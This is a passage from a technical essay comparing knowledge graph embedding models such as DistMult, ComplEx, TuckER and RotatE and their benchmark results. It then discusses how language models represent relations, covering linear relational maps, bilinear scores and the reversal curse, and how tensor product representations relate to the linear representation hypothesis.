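*Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014) tested DistMult, which keeps only the diagonal of each relation's matrix, leaving d parameters per relation. The score, Σ hᵢrᵢtᵢ, stays the same when h and t change places. DistMult therefore treats every relation as symmetric and gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score.

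Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, repaired this by using complex numbers. A complex number a + bi is a pair of real numbers with a particular rule for multiplication, and its conjugate is a − bi. ComplEx multiplies the head, the relation and the conjugate of the tail, entry by entry, and keeps the real part of the sum. For a single entry with h = a + bi, t = c + di and r = p + qi, the score is

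p(ac + bd) + q(ad − bc)

Swapping the head and tail leaves the first term unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. If q = 0, the relation is symmetric, and if p = 0, it is antisymmetric, so it never holds in both directions. Other values mix the two. ComplEx is equivalent to RESCAL with a block-diagonal matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, each with rows (p, q) and (−q, p), so the number of parameters still grows only linearly with d.

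ComplEx is also related to the compressed binding schemes of the 1990s. HolE scores a triple using circular correlation, which Plate used to undo circular convolution. *On the Equivalence of Holographic and Complex Embeddings for Link Prediction* (2017) shows that HolE and ComplEx are equivalent.

TuckER saves parameters in a different way. Balažević, Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *TuckER*, gave each relation a vector r and built its matrix from a shared pool:

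Mᵣ = r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + …

TuckER computes relation matrices with the same formula as the slot matrices of a linearly transformed tensor product representation, with relations in place of positions. On FB15k, with 200 entries in every vector, the shared matrices contain 8 million numbers and each relation adds only 200. RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx are special cases of TuckER. RESCAL is TuckER with one-hot relation vectors, so that no two relations share a matrix.

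### Rotations scored by distance

*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) combines multiplication with distance. It also uses complex vectors, but every entry of a relation has absolute value 1, so multiplying by it rotates a point in the plane without changing its distance from the origin. The rotated head h ∘ r should be close to the tail.

The use of a distance makes RotatE look like TransE, but squaring and expanding it gives

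−‖h ∘ r − t‖² = 2 Re(Σ hᵢrᵢt̄ᵢ) − ‖h‖² − ‖t‖²

The first term is twice the ComplEx score, and it contains all three vectors. RotatE is therefore a multiplicative model with a restriction on the relation and a correction for the lengths of the entity vectors. (Sun and colleagues actually add up the distances for the separate entries without squaring them, so the two models are close relatives but don't give identical rankings.)

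Rotation solves TransE's problem with symmetric relations. Two half turns bring a point back to where it started, so r can consist of 1s and −1s, and spouses can have different vectors. For WordNet's relation "similar to", the angles RotatE learned were all close to zero or half a turn. Negating every angle reverses a relation, and adding the angles of two relations chains them.

Adding angles gives the same result in either order, so RotatE still represents "mother's father" and "father's mother" identically. *Orthogonal Relation Transforms with Graph Context Modeling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) extends the rotations to larger blocks of entries, where order matters because rotations in three or more dimensions generally don't commute. In RotatE, if a head has several tails, h ∘ r can equal only one of them. RotatE can approximate TransE arbitrarily closely, because a short arc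 is almost straight and a small rotation along it is almost a translation.

### Full expressiveness

A model is fully expressive if, for every division of triples into true and false, some choice of vectors separates the true triples from the false ones. The table gives dimensions known to be enough for full expressiveness on a graph with nₑ entities and nᵣ relations. SimplE is a bilinear model that gives each entity one vector as a head and another as a tail.

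| Model | Fully expressive | Sufficient dimensions | For FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | No | | |
| DistMult | No | | |
| ComplEx | Yes | nₑ × nᵣ | 3,446,217 |
| SimplE | Yes | The smaller of nₑ × nᵣ and the number of true facts plus 1 | 310,117 |
| TuckER | Yes | nₑ for entities, nᵣ for relations | 14,541 and 237 |

The proof of TuckER's bound shows how little these bounds mean in practice, even though TuckER's looks much better than the others. Balažević and colleagues give every entity and every relation a one-hot vector, and set Wᵢⱼₖ to 1 if the corresponding triple is true and to −1 if it is false. For FB15k-237, W would have 50 billion entries and would list all the answers, including the ones the model is supposed to predict. Like an atomic pair encoding, it can store any set of facts, but no stored fact provides information about any other.

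A model can predict missing facts only if it can't easily store arbitrary ones. Balažević and colleagues therefore want few dimensions, which force a model to find regularities, and TuckER's vectors have at most 200 entries. Few dimensions can be enough even for relations that look complicated. In a group of n people who each have one spouse, the table of who is married to whom has rank n, so building it exactly takes n outer products. But the scores only have to be positive for spouses and negative for everyone else. Trouillon and colleagues point out that a table of rank 3 can meet this condition for any n, and that ComplEx can represent marriage with a rank of 6.

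Full expressiveness also doesn't require multiplication. *ExpressivE* (2022) proves that a model representing relations as regions of space is fully expressive, building on a similar proof for BoxE, in which the regions are boxes. A fully expressive model may still be unable to represent general rules, such as the rule that every capital of a country is also a city in that country, including any capital added later. *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* (2018) proves that SimplE can't enforce any non-trivial rule of this kind, although it can store any list of facts that happens to obey one.

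### Results and the effect of training

Early comparisons seemed to show large differences between the formulas. Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, suspected that much of this came from training, because new models usually arrived together with new training methods. They trained five models again, trying about 200 combinations of settings for most of them and 60 for TransE. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, later trained many of the same models with 20 random seeds each, mostly with the settings found in 2020. These are the MRRs:

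| Model | FB15k-237, first reported | FB15k-237, 2020 | FB15k-237, 2026 | WN18RR, first reported | WN18RR, 2020 | WN18RR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.24 |
| RESCAL | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.36 | 0.420 | 0.467 | 0.50 |
| DistMult | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.34 | 0.430 | 0.452 | 0.48 |
| ComplEx | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.35 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | | 0.33 | 0.476 | | 0.51 |
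| TuckER | 0.358 | | | 0.470 | | |

The higher WN18RR scores in 2026 are not a sign of progress. Méroué and colleagues removed 210 of the 3,134 test triples because those triples contain entities absent from the training data. If ComplEx had scored close to zero on them, their removal alone would raise its MRR from 0.475 to 0.51.

Better training reversed the order on FB15k-237. TransE had the highest first-reported score of the four older models and now has the lowest, while RESCAL, the oldest, almost matches TuckER. The choice of loss function mattered more than the choice among the bilinear formulas. With a different loss function, ComplEx's best validation score was 0.038 lower, whereas the test scores of RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx differ by at most 0.014.

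ComplEx can't infer chains of relations, which are common in FB15k-237, yet with better training it beat TransE on that dataset. This undermines Sun and colleagues' claim that this inability explained ComplEx's earlier low score. RotatE's advantage on the dataset also came mostly from training. Its designers introduced a method that gives more weight to false triples the model currently scores highly. With this method, RotatE reached 0.338 and TransE 0.332, and without it both reached 0.297.

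On WN18RR, however, tuning has not closed the gap between TransE and the multiplicative models. Many of WordNet's links are symmetric, and TransE's problem with symmetric relations explains the pattern of its errors quite well. If r = 0, the entity closest to h + r is h itself, so the right answer can rank second at best. Its reciprocal rank is then at most ½, which lowers the MRR but hardly affects Hits@10. In the study by Ruffinelli and colleagues, TransE's Hits@10 on WN18RR was 52.0%, slightly above RESCAL's 51.7%, although its MRR was less than half as high. The pattern is even clearer on the older WN18, where TransE ranked the right answer first in only 11% of cases but among the first three in 89%.

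Recent work still uses these formulas as standard baselines. *Knowledge Graph Completion by Intermediate Variables Regularization* (2025), for example, trains several bilinear models with up to 4,000 dimensions. By 2018, ComplEx with very large vectors had already reached 0.370 on FB15k-237 and 0.490 on WN18RR. In the 2026 comparison, NBFNet scored highest on both datasets, with 0.41 and 0.59. It is a graph neural network that searches for paths between two entities instead of comparing two fixed vectors. On a third dataset, CoDEx-S, it scored only 0.36 against ComplEx's 0.46, but with settings that its designers had chosen for FB15k-237.

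Models with similar average scores can also give different answers. In their study of random seeds, Méroué and colleagues found that two RotatE models that differed only in the seed had almost the same MRR on FB15k-237, but shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers. TransE was the most stable model, with nearly eight answers in common. *KGATE* (2026) reports that different libraries produce different predictions for what is supposed to be the same model, and concludes that researchers should compare models only within one library.

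About a third of the test questions in the 2026 comparison went unsolved by all 12 models, even when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of a model's 20 runs ranked the right answer first. Méroué and colleagues suggest that some of these questions may be impossible to answer from the training data. A more expressive formula would not help with those.

### Expressiveness and learnability

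A more expressive model sometimes performs worse. Bordes and colleagues compared TransE with an older model, SE, which multiplies the head by one matrix and the tail by another and measures the distance between the results. SE can reproduce TransE exactly if given one more dimension, but its Hits@10 on FB15k was 39.8%, compared with 47.1% for TransE. SE also did worse on the training data, at 35.5% against 42.7% (without discarding other true answers), so the problem was that training failed to find the good solutions SE allows, not that SE overfitted.

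RESCAL can represent both symmetric and antisymmetric relations, but it can overfit because it has so many parameters. Trouillon and colleagues generated a small graph with 30 entities, one symmetric relation and one antisymmetric relation. RESCAL overfitted quickly on this graph as the dimension of its vectors increased. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation, as expected, and TransE also did poorly, particularly on the antisymmetric one. Random facts of this kind give an advantage to ComplEx, whose only built-in assumption is that relations are symmetric, antisymmetric or a mixture.

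TransE's assumptions help when they fit the data. In the hardest task of the Countries dataset, a model must infer a country's region from its neighbour's location through a chain of three facts. When Sun and colleagues trained the models in the same way, TransE scored 0.96, RotatE 0.95 and ComplEx 0.88, where 1 is perfect. TransE's main weaknesses have little effect here because the task has no symmetric relations between regions and each country has only one right answer.

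A weakness in the formula may also have no effect on a model's score if the benchmark doesn't test for it. *Knowledge Base Completion* (Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst, 2017) showed that a well-tuned DistMult beat almost every model published by then on FB15k, even though it treats all relations as symmetric. Its MRR of 0.798 was as good as the 0.797 that RotatE reached two years later. Sun and colleagues explain that most relations in FB15k connect entities of different types. DistMult gives (USA, nationality, Obama) too high a score, but the test set has no question about the nationality of the USA. In WN18, where nearly all the entities are words and can appear on either side of a relation, DistMult scored 0.797 and RotatE 0.949.

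Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2018) argue in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* that ranking tests are better suited to question answering than to completing a knowledge graph. Every test question has a right answer, so a model isn't penalized for giving high scores to nonsensical triples that no question covers. When they evaluated the models on a different task, performance was unsatisfactory even on datasets that researchers had considered too easy, especially compared with a simple rule-based system.

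## How language models encode relations between entities

Unlike a knowledge graph embedding, a language model has no built-in formula for relations. It learns to complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" by predicting text. To apply the relation, the model has to turn a vector for Miles Davis into a vector for the trumpet. It could add an offset (as TransE does), multiply by a matrix (as RESCAL does), or do something more complicated.

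### Relations as matrices

Representing relations as matrices predates RESCAL. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) gave each concept a vector and each relation a matrix. They trained both so that multiplying the first concept's vector by the relation's matrix would give a vector closer to the second concept's than to any other concept's. In one task, the concepts were the digits 0 to 9 and the relations were the operations from −4 to +4, with results wrapping around so that 9 + 3 = 2. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system got all 90 right with two-dimensional vectors. The digits' vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, and each operation's matrix was nearly a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees.

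An additive model, which sums a digit part and an operation part, can't do this task. Modulo 10, 0 + 4 and 5 − 1 both equal 4, while 0 − 1 and 5 + 4 both equal 9. Changing the digit from 0 to 5 swaps the answers to the two operations, just as changing Alice to Bob swaps the birthplace and workplace, so no such sum can get all four right.

### Extracting a linear map from a language model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. The model computes o from s with a complicated function F, but near any particular subject s₀ we can approximate it by

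F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the rate at which each entry of o changes with each entry of s. Averaging J and F(s₀) − Js₀ over eight subjects gives a matrix W and a constant b for the relation. The approximation is then

o ≈ βWs + b

The researchers added the factor β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, because the local slopes understate how much o changes from one subject to another.

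They tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, keeping only those that GPT-J gets right. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the approximation predicts the same next token as the full model. It averaged 59%, compared with 17% for the constant b alone. In 48% of the relations, the approximation worked for most subjects. Faithfulness reached 93% for superlatives of adjectives and about 85% for capital cities, but only 41% to 46% for people's occupations, depending on the wording of the prompt. For the chief executives of companies it stayed below 6%, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. The relations with the lowest faithfulness were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies.

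Researchers can also invert the maps to edit an entity's vector. To make GPT-J treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, Hernandez and colleagues added W⁺(o′ − o) to his vector, where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, o is the output for Davis, and o′ is the output for the guitarist Cat Stevens. GPT-J then wrote that Miles Davis plays the "guitar live with his band". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, so the directions that W picks out influence the model's answers.

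A pure offset, o ≈ s + b, was less faithful in every category of relation. However, the comparison puts the offset at a disadvantage because s and o come from different layers. A matrix can account for a change of coordinates between those layers and an offset cannot, so the matrix could perform better even if it has nothing to do with the relation.

### Linear in the subject

Wattenberg and Viégas describe linear relational embedding as a generalisation of vector differences. An offset is the special case where the matrix is the identity. Once we consider several relations together, there are three formulas to tell apart:

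| Formula | What the relation r supplies |
|---|---|
| o = Ws + b_r | A constant |
| o = W_r s + b_r | A constant and a matrix of its own |
| o = (r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + …)s + b_r | A constant and the weights for mixing shared matrices |

All three formulas are linear in the subject, apart from the constant, and they are identical when there is only one relation. The first is additive because it has no interaction term between relation and subject. The second has the interaction term (W_r − W̄)(s − s̄), where W̄ and s̄ are averages, and its matrices need not be related to each other at all. In the third, which is also TuckER's formula, the matrices form one third-order tensor, and the product is bilinear in the relation vector r and the subject s. Any set of matrices fits the third formula if r is one-hot, so the formula is informative only if r has fewer entries than there are relations, or if r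 predicts the matrix of a relation left out of the fit.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, test linearity in the subject with a more exact definition. Take a question q with a fixed set of possible answers y, and let f(s) be the model's vector for a text s without the question. The relation is linear if there are weights w_y and constants b_y such that, for every text,

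p(y | s, q) = exp(w_y·f(s) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_z·f(s) + b_z)

where p is the model's own probability for answer y once it has the question, and the sum runs over all possible answers z. The researchers fitted the weights to the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B gave for four questions about sentences: what language they are in, what tense, whether they are subjective, and whether they are true.

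In the middle layers, the fitted weights matched the models' answers about tense and truth with F1 scores of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. For language, they scored 0.98 on Llama but only 0.62 on Gemma. For subjectivity, they scored 0.88 on Llama, but the test was meaningless on Gemma because it gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence. The Jacobian method came close to these scores only for truth. For tense in Gemma, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the fitted weights. Some of the relations on which the Jacobian method failed in 2023 may therefore be linear.

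But these questions have only 2 to 20 possible answers, which makes them much easier than naming a chief executive. The weights are also a kind of linear probe, so they may pick up information that the model doesn't use. And because Valer and colleagues fit separate weights for each question, their results can't show how the relation enters the computation.

### Swapping the matrices

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) combines the constant from one relation with the matrix from another in OLMo-3-7B. It does this for two pairs of relations: the capital and the largest city of 22 countries where these differ, and the sport and the playing position of 24 athletes. It also tests a matrix from a neutral prompt, which says only that the subject "is known for" something. The table gives the number of correct answers.

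| Relation | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Neutral matrix | Constant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (of 22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (of 22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (of 24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (of 24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant seems to determine most of the relation, while the matrix extracts what is distinctive about the subject. The matrices are not fully interchangeable, since a matrix from a question about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The numbers are small, though, and even the right matrix found only 12 of the 22 capitals that OLMo names correctly.

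The additive formula, with one matrix for all relations, works surprisingly well, but these relations are easy for it. In this test, no capital is also the answer to a question about a largest city, so a constant that favours capitals is enough to choose Canberra over Sydney. An additive formula is certain to fail only when two answers trade places, as when one person's birthplace is another's workplace and vice versa. Swapping the matrices for birthplaces and workplaces would therefore be a better test. Rohweder and colleagues would have liked to compare fathers and mothers, whose names are answers of the same kind, but the maps for those relations match the model only 7% of the time.

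Their main result is that we can predict which relations have faithful maps without using the relation. They measured how highly a map from the neutral prompt ranks the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation with faithfulness of 0.74 in OLMo and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. Whether a linear map works seems to depend largely on how strongly the subject's vector is already associated with the answer.

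The paper also reports a flaw in the usual measure of faithfulness, which checks only the first token of the answer. When asked where 91 people studied, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, so a map can match that token without identifying the university.

### One tensor for many relations

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tried the third formula on GPT-J. Each relation's matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the matrices for 47 relations have about 788 million in total. The researchers replaced them all with a small third-order tensor and three matrices that convert between GPT-J's vectors and the tensor's smaller ones. If the smaller vectors have 100 dimensions for the subject, 100 for the output and 8 for the relation, the tensor and three matrices together have 4,096 × (100 + 100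 + 8) + 100 × 100 × 8 parameters, or about 932,000.

Systems with fewer than a million parameters answered more questions correctly than the 47 Jacobian maps, which averaged 41% correct. They also beat compressed matrices trained separately for each relation, so sharing across relations helps. Adding a nonlinear network to process the relation vector first did not help.

This result is weaker evidence about GPT-J than it seems, because Christ and colleagues trained the tensor on the correct answers and measured the compression on the same facts. The tensor averaged 42% on new subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer.

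To explain the compression, they applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, with accuracies of around 65% in every combination. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, instead of specific relations. (Some overlaps have a duller explanation. The map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.)

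For general relations absent from its training, the tensor could produce a working map only when the training set contained a nearly equivalent relation. It did much better on 50 arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13". The researchers withheld a quarter of these from training, and the tensor's maps for them were right 96% of the time on average. With random relation vectors, the tensor could still memorise its training examples but did much worse on new ones. So the maps for arithmetic vary systematically with the relation's vector.

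Even this does not show that relation and subject have to multiply, because ordinary addition works with an additive formula. Let o = (s + r, 1), where s is the starting number and r the number to add, and give each possible answer t the output vector (t, −t²/2). The score of t is then

t(s + r) − t²/2

which is largest when t = s + r, although o is the sum of a subject part (s, 1) and a relation part (r, 0). The wrap-around arithmetic that Paccanaro and Hinton used would be a better test, because there every additive formula fails.

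### Bilinear structure and the reversal curse

A language model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot say who Mary Stone's husband is. This failure is known as the reversal curse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, connect it to a different kind of bilinearity, in subject and object instead of subject and relation. They score a possible fact with RESCAL's formula, sᵀM_r o. Since

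sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

a matrix that recognises husbands will, when transposed, recognise wives.

The researchers trained 27 transformers, each with 206 million parameters, on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who everyone's father and mother were, which a model could infer from the facts about spouses and children. The models differed in weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights during training. All of them learned the training facts perfectly, but every model with weight decay below 1 did badly on the missing facts. At higher values, some models answered nearly all of the missing facts correctly and others failed.

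Kim and colleagues then fitted offsets, Jacobian maps and bilinear scores to the models' vectors and tested them on new families. In a model without the reversal curse, the bilinear score identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. The other two methods were right about one third of the time or less, and offsets worked only for husbands and wives. We would also expect one third from a score with no interaction between subject and object, because each family has three husbands and such a score would rank the same one highest for all three wives. In a model with the curse, none of the formulas worked well.

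Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a matrix that identified fathers. This result is better evidence of structure than the success of the transposed matrices, which follows almost directly from the identity above. But a bilinear score can work even if each person's vector is a plain sum, for example of one part for the family and one for the position in the family tree.

The researchers also edited the same models, fine-tuning one layer at a time to give a person a different husband, in 50 separate edits per model. Nearly all the edits succeeded, but only models without the curse also updated the facts that follow from the edit, such as who the new husband's wife and children are. The best accuracy of a model's bilinear score predicted how well it updated these facts, with an R² of 0.939. But if the models fall into two distinct groups, almost anything that separates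 the groups would give a high R², so this is not strong evidence that the bilinear structure causes the consistency. The models were also small and trained only on artificial text, and the paper does not establish whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers fail to reverse facts because they form one vector for an entity when reading its name and a different one when about to produce it, and don't connect the two. Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers did learn to reverse facts when each entity had a single learned vector in place of a name, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 for the right answer. With ordinary names, learning about one entity also disturbs the vectors of entities with similar names, because the same weights help to produce them. A design that predicts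 the object's vector instead of its name largely avoided the reversal curse, but it did worse when more entities shared parts of their names.

The two explanations are compatible. Transposing M exchanges subject and object, which helps only if a person has the same vector as subject and as object. Tensor product representations explain systematicity only under the same condition.

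## Is multiplicative binding compatible with the linear representation hypothesis?

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims, and tensor product representations (TPRs) agree with some of them and contradict others. By the count in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, two new papers used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Four of the claims matter for binding:

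1. The readout claim: a linear probe can recover a concept from an activation.
2. The steering claim: adding a fixed vector to an activation changes a concept in a predictable way.
3. The concept-sum claim: an activation is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each concept present.
4. The parts claim: the vector for a complex concept, such as cats-as-subject, is the sum of vectors for its parts, "cats" and "subject".

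Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connect the readout and steering claims. They take pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and ask whether the vector from one word to the other points the same way in every pair. If it does, the pairs supply both a probe and a steering vector for the concept. To convert one into the other, they introduce a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Steering must also be selective, so a vector that changes "king" to "queen" should not affect whether the next word is English or French.

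*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that this theory covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can distinguish, and that no such pair exists for truthfulness. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The theorems also concern only a model's last layer, whereas according to the survey, linear structure is clearest in the middle layers in most experiments.

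### Reading and steering a TPR

Suppose h = W vec(T) + b, where T = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ and W preserves all the information in T. If the role vectors are linearly independent, unbinding recovers the filler of any role with a linear map, so the readout claim holds for questions like "which word is the subject?" It also holds for questions that ignore roles. Adding up all the unbinding vectors gives

T(u₁ + u₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + …

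which is the plain sum of the word vectors. In the earlier example with a = (1, 2) and b = (3, −1), u₁ + u₂ is (1, 0), and multiplying either arrangement by it gives (4, 1), or a + b. The plain sum is therefore a linear projection of the TPR, and any linear probe that works on the sum has a counterpart that works on the TPR.

The readout claim can fail when the role vectors are linearly dependent, as in an onion code whose role vectors have one entry each. Even when the role vectors are linearly independent, the claim fails for questions about two role-filler pairs together, such as whether the subject and the object are the same word.

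A role in a TPR is a subspace, because the products f ⊗ r for a fixed role r span as many dimensions as the filler vectors do. This is still linear in a reasonable sense. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, credit a 2024 note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with the point that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. They also cite Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, which need two dimensions rather than a single direction. This arrangement need not involve binding, since the days could be fillers whose vectors lie on a circle.

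The steering claim holds when the edit is bound to a role. Let g be the difference between the filler vectors for "queen" and "king". Adding W vec(g r_subjectᵀ) changes "king" to "queen" in subject position, regardless of the rest of the sentence. It does not change the object, because unbinding the object multiplies the added term by r_subject·u_object, which is zero. The edit is therefore selective, as Park and colleagues require. If we instead bind g to some other vector s, the filler of role j changes by (s·uⱼ)g, so the edit may affect several words by different amounts.

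Adding the same vector to every sentence's activation cannot exchange subject and object. Exchanging them twice restores the original sentence, but adding a nonzero vector twice does not restore the original activation. This is true of any representation that distinguishes a sentence from its exchanged version. In a tensor product representation (TPR), however, a single matrix can exchange subject and object in every sentence.

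### Pairs as features

A TPR satisfies the concept-sum claim if we count each filler–role pair as a concept, because a pair contributes the same vector W vec(f rᵀ) wherever it occurs. It does not satisfy the claim if the only concepts are words and roles, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words and roles. The interaction term makes the parts claim false for any TPR that binds.

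The table compares a TPR with two alternatives, assuming that the layer has enough dimensions for each.

| | Sum of word vectors | Unrelated vector for each pair | TPR with independent roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can identify the subject | No | Yes | Yes |
| One vector changes the subject from "cats" to "dogs" in any sentence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each activation is a sum of concept vectors | Yes, for words | Yes, for pairs | Yes, for pairs |
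| A pair's vector is a word vector plus a role vector | Yes, with role vectors of zero | No | No |

An atomic pair encoding and a tensor product representation (TPR) have the same answer in every row. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can therefore say that binding is no problem for it, because pairs are just more features.

OthelloGPT is a precedent in which the same activations look linear or nonlinear depending on which property we call a feature. According to the survey, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. If we write both a piece's colour and the player to move as 1 or −1, then "mine" is their product. The network has a direction for this product, so "mine" counts as linear. Recovering the colour requires multiplying by the player to move again, which a linear probe cannot do.

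The reply is correct, but it would work for any encoding, because if anything may count as a concept, then a whole sentence may, and every encoding is a sum with one term. The survey raises a similar objection to the weak version of the hypothesis, which says that *some* features are directions. A defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that it was not one of those features.

The survey recommends fixing the model, the place in the network, the feature, the dataset and the tolerated error before testing. Researchers should also say whether they claim that a probe can decode the feature or that the network uses it. The choice of dataset is crucial for binding because, if people are always subjects and things are always objects, a probe can find the subject in a plain sum of word vectors.

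### Which changes count as changes of description

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until we say when two representations count as the same. Networks with different weights can compute the same function. In attention, for example, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every score q·k unchanged but generally changes the angle between two keys. The angle therefore depends on the choice of weights, even among networks that compute the same function.

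A group action is a set of reversible transformations together with a rule for how each one changes the objects it acts on. Yao and colleagues consider three nested groups of transformations. Affine maps, h → Ah + t with any invertible A, preserve the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another. Similarities, which only rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale, also preserve angles. Isometries, which don't rescale, preserve lengths as well. A claim that remains true under a larger group depends less on the choice of coordinates.

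Probes and steering vectors transform differently when activations change from h to Ah. A steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same readings. Suppose that v and w are both (1, 1), and we double the first coordinate of every activation. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (½, 1). Their inner product is still 2, so adding the steering vector still raises the probe's reading by 2, but the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8. We therefore have to choose an inner product before we can say whether a probe and a steering vector point the same way.

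According to Yao and colleagues, a complete claim specifies the group of transformations, the kind of object, the procedure for finding it and the property the object is supposed to have. Transforming the activations and then applying the procedure must give the same result as applying the procedure first and then transforming its output. The difference between two average activations passes this test for every affine map, but the direction of greatest variance does not, because stretching the space can change which direction varies most.

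One objection is that training produces a particular network, and its geometry is a fact about that network regardless of what other weights would have done. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that a more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry recurs across training runs. This seems right, and it makes their proposal less radical than it first sounds, because researchers may still study angles as long as they don't assume that the function determines them.

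We can apply the same test to TPRs. An affine change of coordinates x ↦ Ax + t turns W vec(T) + b into AW vec(T) + (Ab + t), which is again a linearly transformed TPR with the same fillers and roles. Whether a set of activations has this form therefore doesn't depend on the choice of affine coordinates. However, the activations don't determine the angles between role vectors, because we can replace every role vector r by Cr, for any invertible matrix C, and adjust W so that no activation changes.

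Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their factorization of OthelloGPT's probes is not unique, so the board-like pattern in the cosines between the square vectors must depend partly on which of the equivalent factorizations training happened to produce. Their controls went through the same training, so the comparison with them is still informative. But the number of entries the square vectors need is a firmer finding than the angles between them.

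### When any table is a TPR

If every filler and every role has a one-hot vector, each filler-role pair has its own column of W. Any table of pair vectors, even one of random numbers, is therefore a linearly transformed TPR.

The filler and role vectors don't have to be one-hot. If the fillers are linearly independent and so are the roles, then all their outer products are linearly independent too, and a matrix can map them to any chosen vectors. This holds, for example, for the fillers (1, 2) and (3, −1) with the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1). In general, the formula can produce any set of pair vectors if filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers and role vectors have at least as many entries as there are roles.

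Zhang and McCoy's main fits are all in this range, partly because they chose role vectors large enough for exact unbinding. Their argument against atomic pairs therefore depends on the withheld pairs.

The dispute is therefore about shared factors, such as whether the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object both come from one shorter vector for "cats". The counts below show how much this restricts an encoding with 10,000 fillers, 20 roles and activations with 4,096 entries. They are based on filler vectors with 100 entries and TPR role vectors with five (both invented sizes), and they omit the constant b.

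| Encoding | Numbers needed | For each new filler | For each new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated vector for each pair | 819,200,000 | 81,920 | 40,960,000 |
| The same, within a 500-dimensional subspace | 102,048,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Slots with a separate matrix for each role | 9,192,000 | 100 | 409,600 |
| TPR | 3,048,100 | 100 | 5 |
| Filler part plus role part, no interaction | 1,491,520 | 100 | 4,096 |

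The TPR's pair vectors also lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, but specifying them takes about a thirtieth as many numbers as specifying unrelated vectors in that subspace. So vectors can span few dimensions without having shared factors. The purely additive code takes the fewest numbers to specify, but it can't bind.

These counts measure how much each hypothesis rules out, not how much memory a network uses, since a network computes the vectors as needed instead of storing them in a table. The formula can fit anything with 4,096 free numbers per pair, but it could easily fail with about 15, so a good fit with that few is evidence for it.

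### Three positions

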